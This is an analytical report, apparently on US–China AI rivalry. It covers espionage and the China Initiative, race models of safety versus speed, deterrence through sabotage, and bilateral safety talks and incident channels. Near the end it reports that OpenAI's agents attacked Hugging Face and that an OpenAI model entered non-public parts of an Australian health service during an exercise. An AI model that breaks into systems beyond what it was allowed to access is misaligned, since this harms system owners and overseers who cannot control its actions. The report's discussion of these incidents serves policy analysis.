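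Investigators do better by combining independent evidence. If Larkspur gave the 250 or so flagged employees a second test, equally accurate and unrelated to the first, only 12 or 13 innocent people would fail both, along with about two agents. A record of someone copying restricted files reduces the number of suspects much further. But the second test has to be independent of the first. If a manager suspects a researcher because she phones her parents in Wuhan, and an investigator then counts the same calls against her, they still have only one piece of evidence.

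### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute Chinese trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Many of the suspects were researchers. The Justice Department never published a definition of what made a case part of the initiative, so Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* built their own database from press releases and court records and published it in December 2021.

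In 2021, MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative, with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors had moved towards "research integrity" cases, typically against academics accused of failing to disclose a Chinese post or grant on an American form. These made up about half of the new cases in 2020. Failing to disclose such ties can be a crime, and an undisclosed Chinese salary may be worth investigating, but the omission does not show that the academic stole secrets.

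About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted when the database came out. That low rate partly reflects defendants who were in China, beyond the reach of American courts, or still awaiting trial. The research-integrity cases are a fairer test, and many of them failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a jury could not agree on a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a year after his arrest because they concluded they could not prove it.

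The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said genuine security concerns had driven the cases and that he had found no sign of racial prejudice in the decisions to bring them. But he accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

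In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), law professor Andrew Kim examined whether defendants of Chinese descent were treated differently. He studied a sample of 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, and inferred their ethnicity from their names. People with Chinese names made up 17% of defendants before 2009 and 52% afterwards. That increase could simply mean that more of them were stealing secrets, so Kim also compared the outcomes of the cases. Of the defendants with Chinese names, 21% were never found guilty of espionage or any other serious crime, compared with 11% of those with Western names.

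Kim's comparison assumes that if prosecutors demand equally good evidence against everyone, their charges should fail about equally often across groups. A higher failure rate for one group therefore suggests that prosecutors accepted weaker evidence against it. Another possible explanation is that witnesses and documents in China are hard to obtain, so some guilty people may go free for lack of evidence. The sample is also small, and names are an imperfect guide to ethnicity. Still, Kim's result is hard to explain if prosecutors charged only guilty people, and he found it in cases from before the China Initiative began.

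### Researchers who leave or stay away

False accusations affect many more people than those accused. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 professors of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 (*Caught in the Crossfire*, 2023). Of those who replied, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for them. Fear was greater in engineering and computer science than in many other fields. Of all respondents, 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

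An advocacy group for Asian American scholars distributed the survey, and frightened people had more reason to answer it, so the percentages probably overstate the fear among all such professors. Professors who think about leaving also may not go. But Xie and colleagues also examined the addresses on scientific papers, and found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving American institutions rose from about 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021. The pandemic and better pay in China must account for some of the increase.

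Later studies have tried to isolate the effect of the political tension. *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn and colleagues, compared students with Chinese names to other students. Between 2016 and 2019 the Chinese students became 16% less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay in the United States after graduating. They went more often to other English-speaking countries. A 2024 study by Ruixue Jia and colleagues examined American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Those who had collaborators in China became less productive than similar scientists with collaborators elsewhere.

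AI depends on these researchers more than most fields do. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, used papers presented at a leading conference in 2022 to estimate where top AI researchers came from. It found that 38% of those working at American institutions came from China and 37% from the United States, up from 27% and 31% three years earlier. MacroPolo published the 38% figure in March 2024, and press coverage of Coxon's interview repeated it in October 2026. It assigned people to countries by their first degree, so the Chinese share includes some who are now American citizens. Antena 3 misreported the figure, saying that almost 40% of employees at American AI laboratories are Chinese. MacroPolo's sample included universities and left out anyone who had not written a paper for the conference, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less of their research than universities do.

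A newer study, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in late 2025, covered 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019. Of these, 87 were still at an American institution and ten had moved to China, so there has been no general exodus of top researchers. The damage is more likely to appear among students who go to Toronto or London instead of the United States, and American companies will not notice their absence.

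In the best-known precedent, the United States handed China the knowledge it was trying to protect. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government revoked his security clearance, alleging that he was a communist, and restricted him for five years before letting him go to China. EESC describes him as the father of China's missile and space programmes. Officials never proved that he had spied. Even if their suspicions were right, it is hard to see how he could have helped China more by spying than he did after they sent him there.

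### Do few cases mean few spies?

People who worry more about espionage reply that prosecutors bring few cases because investigators catch few spies. Austin Berglas, who used to run the FBI's cyber branch in New York, told the Times that the public cases are only a small part of the total, especially in AI. Tromblay (2025) takes a similar view of the most serious cases. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage, and a careful insider is harder to detect than a hacker because she already has authorized access.

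There is good evidence that detection is weak. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at the Commerce Department until early 2025, had about 150 agents and 40 analysts to cover more than 32 million exports a year, or over 200,000 per agent. Until October 2024, his staff could check only about 800 of some 40,000 annual licence applications against certain intelligence records. A new computer system then let them check far more, and it flagged more than 420 of the first 7,300, nearly 6%, for review. These reviews often find nothing, but the old system would have missed most of the flagged applications. HSToday's *GAO* reports that an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's spending watchdog, found in April 2026 that DCSA's computers lacked the tools to spot risks and regional trends easily.

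AI companies may be even harder to monitor from outside. They have their own reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI did after a hacker got into its internal messaging in 2023. Case counts also depend on how much effort the government puts into enforcement. Axelrod said that the strike force had brought 50% more cases than investigators had in the previous two years, which is more likely to reflect the extra prosecutors than a jump in crime. The administration has since disbanded the strike force, and in early November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American companies from foreign spies. Changes in the number of cases after either decision would not by themselves show that theft or spying had become more or less common.

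The iceberg argument also has a weakness, because almost any number of cases can be made to fit it. A high number of prosecutions can be read as evidence that spies are common, and a low number as evidence that they are well hidden. An official told Air University that the FBI opens an espionage case every 12 hours on average, or about 730 a year, far more than prosecutors charge in any year. Some of the difference must be guilty people whom investigators could not catch or could not convict without revealing secrets, and some must be innocent people who sent an odd email or knew the wrong person. The totals do not show how large either group is.

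A better estimate is possible in principle. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose that Larkspur's staff found 10 agents over several years, and the FBI, working separately, found 12, including four of the same people. If every agent was equally likely to be found, the total would be about 10 × 12 / 4, or 30. The two searches would have found 18 different people, leaving about 12 undetected. In practice the most careful agents would escape both searches, so the true number would be higher. No AI company or agency has published the figures needed for this rough calculation.

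Weak detection is a good reason to improve security, but it does not make any particular employee more likely to be a spy. The better response is to limit and record everyone's access to the most valuable files, whatever their nationality. Monitoring software on a work computer caught Xiaoqing Zheng, the General Electric engineer, and would have done so wherever he was born.

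## What race models and strategic arguments predict

The harm from a theft depends partly on how both countries react. Economists and political scientists study these reactions with formal models in which competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed. In the best-known model, a theft that narrows the leader's lead makes a disaster more likely. Later models give mixed results, and some suggest that theft weakens both the case for racing and the case for slowing down.

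### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

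Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader picks a safety level *s*, the follower can respond in two ways:

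- Overtake: the follower wins if it cuts its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, so that is its expected payoff.
- Give way: the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.

The follower gives way if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* exceeds 1.

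With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the follower steals enough to halve the lead, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. The leader still wins, so the extra danger comes from its decision to cut safety in response to the theft.

| Enmity | Lead before the theft | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after the theft halves the lead |
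|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

In race models, a leader far enough ahead of a rival that isn't very hostile can lose half its lead and stay just as careful. The follower's enmity matters as much as the lead, because it determines how much risk the follower would take to get ahead. With a lead of 0.5, an increase in enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. American sanctions or a false accusation of theft could therefore raise the danger without changing the lead, if they made Chinese developers more hostile.

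### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

A spy inside Larkspur, the invented American company, could shorten its lead by copying its training recipe for a rival. She could also report how far along its next model is, which would tell the rival how large the lead is without changing it. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about a competitor's progress can be dangerous in itself.

They assumed that chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ. A high μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

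| Enmity | μ | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when neither team knows either team's capability, because a team that might already be well ahead has less reason to cut corners on safety. When both teams know both capabilities, they cut corners if they turn out to be close. When each knows only its own, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Which of these last two situations is more dangerous depends on the enmity between the teams and on how much capability matters.

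Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. If one state leads by *d* in net performance (capability minus safety), its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning when *m* is 6, and more than 99% when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety again approaches Δ/*e*.

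Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, this happens when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because a state that learns it is far behind competes less, and one that learns it is close gains less by cutting corners.

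The historical cases illustrate how information about one country's progress can either calm or alarm its rival. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. An accurate spy report might have prevented some of that buildup. But when the Soviet Union openly demonstrated its progress by launching Sputnik, the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. A few selected cases cannot test the theory, but they make it more plausible.

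Emery-Xu and colleagues liken public knowledge to a world in which espionage makes secrets impossible to keep. They do not model the decision to spy, though they suggest it for future work. They also do not model what happens when spies obtain technology as well as information.

### The danger from a rival that is behind

Theft that lets a follower catch up may not always make the race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race between two states. In each period a state can deploy its technology or wait until it understands the technology better. Deploying early might win the race but might also cause a disaster that harms both states.

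A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits. If it catches up, it starts to compete, and the danger rises. A hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of winning gambles on immature technology because it expects to lose otherwise, and the leader may then take more risks to finish first. If this laggard catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the danger falls.

By that reasoning, theft could make a race safer if it let a desperate rival catch up. But Stafford and colleagues also expect that a world without secrets would turn some hopeless laggards into capable ones, and they warn against helping laggards as a general policy. They model capability and understanding as one quantity, "knowledge". But a thief with a stolen model could have a powerful system without the understanding that its developers gained while building it, and might be more dangerous than either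 a weak laggard or an equal.

Some behavioural evidence supports the idea that those who are behind in a race take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, and their choices also depended on what their opponent had just done. This is weak evidence about officials in Beijing, because participants in an experiment don't have a government's advisers or face its consequences, but it does show that the behaviour can occur outside mathematical models.

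The leader can also try to negotiate restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact can work only for some sizes of the gap between the two. Theft would make a pact harder to reach, because a laggard has less reason to accept restrictions in return for discoveries it can steal.

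### When the leader's progress leaks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) comes closer to modelling theft. In its model, the follower progresses through its own research and through "diffusion", which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. Diffusion includes published papers and hired researchers as well as stolen secrets. The follower's speed is *a* + δ*G*, where *a* is the speed of its own research, δ is the share closed each month and *G* is the gap.

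If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap shrinks, so the follower slows down and catches up after ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months. Gan uses figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Those figures imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. A follower with the same lag that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in six months.

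Gan then uses the model to compare policies. He represents hardware restrictions by cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, which lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. He represents better security by halving diffusion, which lengthens it to 14.9 months. If the leader uses the extra time to pause longer and do safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%, compared with 80% if both countries race.

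Those percentages depend on assumptions that nobody has measured, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if a single country develops AI at full speed. Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. For example, after a two-year mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone but 79% if the other country's project continues to completion, so quoting only one figure assumes an answer about what happens after the race.

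None of these models can show that the United States and China behave this way. Nobody knows the value of *e* in Beijing or Washington, or whether either government has a single value. A "player" can be several officials who disagree, as in the Trump administration's long argument over renting chips to Chinese companies. The companies developing AI also have their own aims.

### Spying as a way to keep the peace

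Each side finds it easier to hold back if it can see that the other is holding back too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. If the better system gets ahead of safety research, it could cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If both companies' profits would grow by 10% a year when both race and by 5% when both keep to the pace of safety research, racing is worse for both when it brings a risk of disaster above about 5% a year.

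One company may still be tempted to pull ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the stable outcome when risk is low, either racing or restraint can be stable when risk is intermediate, and racing is no longer stable when risk is high. If companies can hide new capabilities for a time, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

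Spying can shorten that delay. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites, which they used to check compliance with missile limits. Some of the Chinese phishing aimed at American policy experts may serve a similar purpose, because a government that knows what Washington plans to do is less likely to prepare for something worse.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a plan for deterrence that relies on spying. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Schmidt chaired the commission that called on the United States to win the AI competition. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it thought the rival was about to gain dominance through superintelligence. It could begin by secretly disrupting training, move on to open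 cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If both sides expect this, neither has much to gain from rushing to build superintelligence. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state has to spy to know when a rival is getting close and what to sabotage.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot reliably see how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellite photographs of data centres would not reveal a new training method that needs far fewer chips. A state might therefore miss a breakthrough, or attack because of a false alarm.

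The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because this plan threatens an attack to prevent a technology from being built rather than retaliation after an attack. Bombing a data centre on American or Chinese soil could start a war, so the threat may not be believable, and carrying it out could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war. Technological change could also make the deterrence temporary, a point Gan credits to *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

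In Gan's model, deterrence can work without perfect visibility. Both countries agree to pause and pay for monitoring. With his assumed payoffs, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter cheating. But if one country underestimates how much the other wants to win, the other may cheat anyway, and at that detection rate it would succeed 68% of the time.

Computing power also keeps growing during Gan's pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that cheats could catch up. It would need 12 months at the start but only 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap had not changed. In his main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving those costs extends that to almost 32 months, and doubling them rules out an agreement from the start. Reliable spying might reduce the costs, although Gan does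 not model it.

The access a spy needs to check Larkspur's progress would often let her copy its methods too, so Larkspur's security team cannot easily keep out thieves while letting in spies who only want to look. Agreed inspections could better separate checking from copying, by letting inspectors count chips and audit training runs without taking the model. The leader could also try to reduce the fear that leads to sabotage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies how a state might convince a rival that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty.

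Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give a good reason to think that openly racing to build superintelligence would be dangerous for the country attempting it. Their plan is less convincing as a lasting substitute for an agreement, because it relies on each side interpreting secret intelligence correctly in a crisis.

### "The US cannot slow down because China will not"

*Against racing to AGI* defines the racing view as the belief that a country, usually the United States, should make reaching AGI before others its main goal in AI. The argument against slowing down has four premises:

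1. The first country to build the most advanced AI will gain a large and lasting advantage.
2. China will go as fast as it can, whatever the United States does.
3. If the United States slows down, China will therefore get there first.
4. For the United States, that would be worse than the extra risk of disaster from going fast.

The first premise is weaker if national power comes mainly from spreading AI through the economy, as Jeffrey Ding argues. But officials may reasonably decline to rely on that argument, because a small chance of permanent disadvantage could matter a great deal.

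The second premise is the most doubtful. The public evidence that Beijing is racing towards AGI is thin, and China's speed may depend on America's. In Gan's model, a follower that gets most of its progress from the leader slows down when the leader stops. American officials who say that copying is the main reason the gap narrowed should therefore expect an American pause to slow China too. Greater Chinese self-reliance would strengthen the argument for racing but weaken the claim that China relies on theft.

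A Chinese official could make the same argument with the names reversed. If both governments accept it, each makes the other's second premise true. Whether they can escape the race depends on what each side prefers. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather continue even if the other stopped, while in a trust dilemma, each would rather stop, but only if the other does too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests.

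The measures in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) can show when cheating on an agreement is worthwhile. Suppose continued cooperation is worth 1, winning is worth 2, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If the other side detects cheating quickly, the cheater has about an even chance of winning the race that follows. Cheating then has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 = 1, minus any loss from the risk of catastrophe, so it is no better than cooperating. If detection is slow and the cheater has a 90% chance of winning, cheating is better than cooperating unless the race carries a risk of catastrophe above about 44%. Good monitoring could therefore change the two governments' situation from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma.

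Supporters of racing can cite *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race with a large prize for finishing first. Its players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite result at high levels of risk. One reason may be that the companies in their model can watch each other, stop and start again, so a pause by one can lead to a pause by the other. A country that expects its rival to go ahead regardless gets no such benefit from stopping.

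The third premise depends on how long the slowdown lasts and what form it takes. The best Chinese models were six to eight months behind in mid-2026, which leaves room for only a short American pause. Gan also finds that some one-sided slowdowns backfire. In his model, if the leader alone slows down whenever its own risk passes a ceiling, the chance of a global catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up late in the race, when the systems are most dangerous. This gives supporters of racing a good argument against badly designed domestic rules.

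The fourth premise compares a disaster with a Chinese victory. Suppose a rushed American project would avoid disaster with a probability of 60%, and a more careful Chinese one with a probability of 80%. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, where *e* measures hostility between the rivals, Washington would prefer to rush if 0.6 is greater than 0.8(1 − *e*). This is true for any *e* above 0.25, so even moderate hostility is enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. But the comparison assumes that the United States will certainly win if it rushes and China will certainly win if it doesn't. If rushing also makes China rush, the United States could take the extra risk and still lose.

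The argument is fairly strong against a long halt by the United States alone. It is much weaker against a short pause, and it does not apply to a slowdown that both countries adopt and can verify.

### "A slowdown is futile because China can steal any lead"

A more pessimistic argument starts from theft:

1. Chinese actors can steal or copy any important American advance soon after it is made.
2. An American lead therefore cannot last.
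3. The point of slowing down is to spend part of that lead on making AI safer.
4. With no lasting lead to spend, the United States would gain nothing by slowing down.

The first premise goes beyond the evidence, since no public case confirms that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and Chinese developers remained months behind even after extensive distillation. The premise could become true later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) stresses that a thief could easily move a copy of the weights, and cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a foreign power obtains a leading model's weights and a sprint follows.

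The third premise leaves out slowdowns that do not use up the lead. If both countries pause, the gap can stay the same while safety research continues. Safety research can also help the follower, so the United States may benefit if China copies it.

A more basic problem is that theft erases a lead gained by racing as easily as one that would be used to proceed more cautiously. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the dilemma this creates for an American project to build superintelligence. If espionage works, rivals may keep pace, and the United States would pay for the research and accept the risks of going fast while a rival received much of the benefit. If espionage fails, rivals may attack the project to stop it.

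Gan's equation gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose the leader moves at a steady speed *v* and the follower now matches it, so the gap *G* is constant. Then *v* = *a* + δ*G*, and the lead in months, *G*/*v*, is (1 − *a*/*v*)/δ. In this simplified version, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month and that the follower's own research supplies about a fifth of its speed.

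| Change | Eventual lead | Follower's eventual speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | Same as now |
| The leader doubles its speed | 6.8 months | Double |
| Diffusion falls by half | 12 months | Same as now |

However fast the leader goes, its lead never exceeds about seven and a half months, because its discoveries keep speeding up the follower. But doubling the leader's speed would more than double the gap in capability, and supporters of racing could argue that this gap matters more than the number of months. Racing would still make sense if a few months with a much better system were enough to win. In that case, however, the lead would still be valuable despite theft, and the United States could also choose to use some of those months for safety.

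Theft creates a problem for a pause by the United States alone. If China could copy everything immediately, the two countries would start the pause level, and China's first original advance could put it ahead before the United States had time to notice and respond. Near-perfect theft is therefore a poor reason to race, but a strong reason for better security or for a pause that both countries can verify.

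Security can also reduce only part of the diffusion in Gan's model. American companies can protect their weights and watch for false accounts, but Chinese developers will still read published papers and hire people who have worked elsewhere. The share of diffusion that comes from theft is unknown. If it is half or less, the table gives an upper limit on what better security could achieve.

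## What has happened to safety cooperation under the rivalry

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit what either country builds, so they are still far from the verifiable pause that looks most promising in models of AI races. Accusations of theft have not stopped the talks, but they give both governments a reason to withhold the details that would make the talks useful.

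### From Geneva to Washington

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised technical risks and China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation, led by a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America, objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second meeting before Biden left office.

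In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had announced plans to do otherwise, so the promise required little change from them, and it included no means of verification. But both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to TAG24, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also promised a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". That aim conflicts with Chinese companies' strategy of competing through open-weight models, which anyone can download, including terrorists and criminals. To achieve it, Beijing would have to stop its developers from publishing their most capable models. It may be willing to impose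 some limits. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data.

Before the US and China began their AI dialogue, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing American chip exports at separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. Instead, the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of the eighth round of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Both have direct access to their presidents and can trade concessions across many subjects. But Bessent, the chief American negotiator on safety, had also spent months as a leading advocate of tighter rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, the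 kind of restriction Beijing most resents.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, two weeks after American intelligence and security agencies published their advisory on distillation. He and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".

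According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the White House said the leaders preferred the term "super intelligence" for the emerging technologies that the arrangement covers. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term, but China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reported. Under the US wording, an American official could argue that a failure in an ordinary AI system falls outside the channel, while a Chinese official reading the Chinese text could expect a warning.

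### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected them to compare their best methods of testing new models ahead of release and of making sure that people stay in control of the technology. China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither subject, so these may be American hopes more than an agreed agenda.

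Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, Washington had announced its new rule on overseas data centres, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. China's account of the meeting does not mention chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. According to the Chinese account, Xi urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks together, and Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the account does not describe any specific safety mechanism.

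The wider summit added little on AI safety. APEC's leaders adopted documents on trade, connectivity and innovation. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), an account from a Russian state outlet, does not list AI among the declaration's subjects.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this commitment. China's Foreign Ministry wrote only that AI should stay under human control,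 without mentioning limits on military systems.

The promise is vague, even if both presidents meant it. In the same interview, Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and of "major military actions", which are very different commitments. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or must confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, an army could keep the promise while software chose hundreds of targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. The Pentagon wants similar speed, so both armed forces have a reason to interpret "involved" loosely.

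UDN reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. As of 4 December, neither government appears to have announced that it had. They may have met quietly, postponed the meeting because of the dispute over chips, or fallen behind schedule. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

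| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Talks on risks and benefits | Both governments agreed, and held one round in September |
| Warnings of serious incidents | Both agreed in principle |
| Exchange on testing before release | Bessent expects it; China's summary does not list it |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent announced it; no written text contains it |
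| What counts as an incident, who answers, what happens next | No public definition |
| Limits on developing AI | No agreement |
| Chips | Washington is tightening its controls regardless of the talks |

### How an incident channel would have to work

Before a warning can be acted on, a company has to notice that something has gone wrong and tell its own government, which has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to the other government. Someone there then has to receive the message and know what to do with it.

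The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Existing rules are poorly suited to this purpose. California's 2025 law on frontier models generally gives companies 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and the reports go to a state office rather than the federal government. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but not all AI incidents are cybersecurity incidents.

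A company also cannot report an attack by its own AI agents until it realises they may be responsible. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and by OpenAI's account it recognised on 20 July that they were probably responsible. Had they attacked a Chinese platform, Beijing would have had a week to draw its own conclusions about who was responsible before Washington could have warned it.

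The threshold for sending a warning is also unsettled. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, and OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have.

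If the threshold is too low, officials will receive so many warnings that they stop reading them carefully, but if it is too high, the two sides would not use the channel during the smaller incidents that would let them practise. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model than the 1963 hotline. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. That event was easier to define than an AI incident because a detonation is hard to confuse with anything else.

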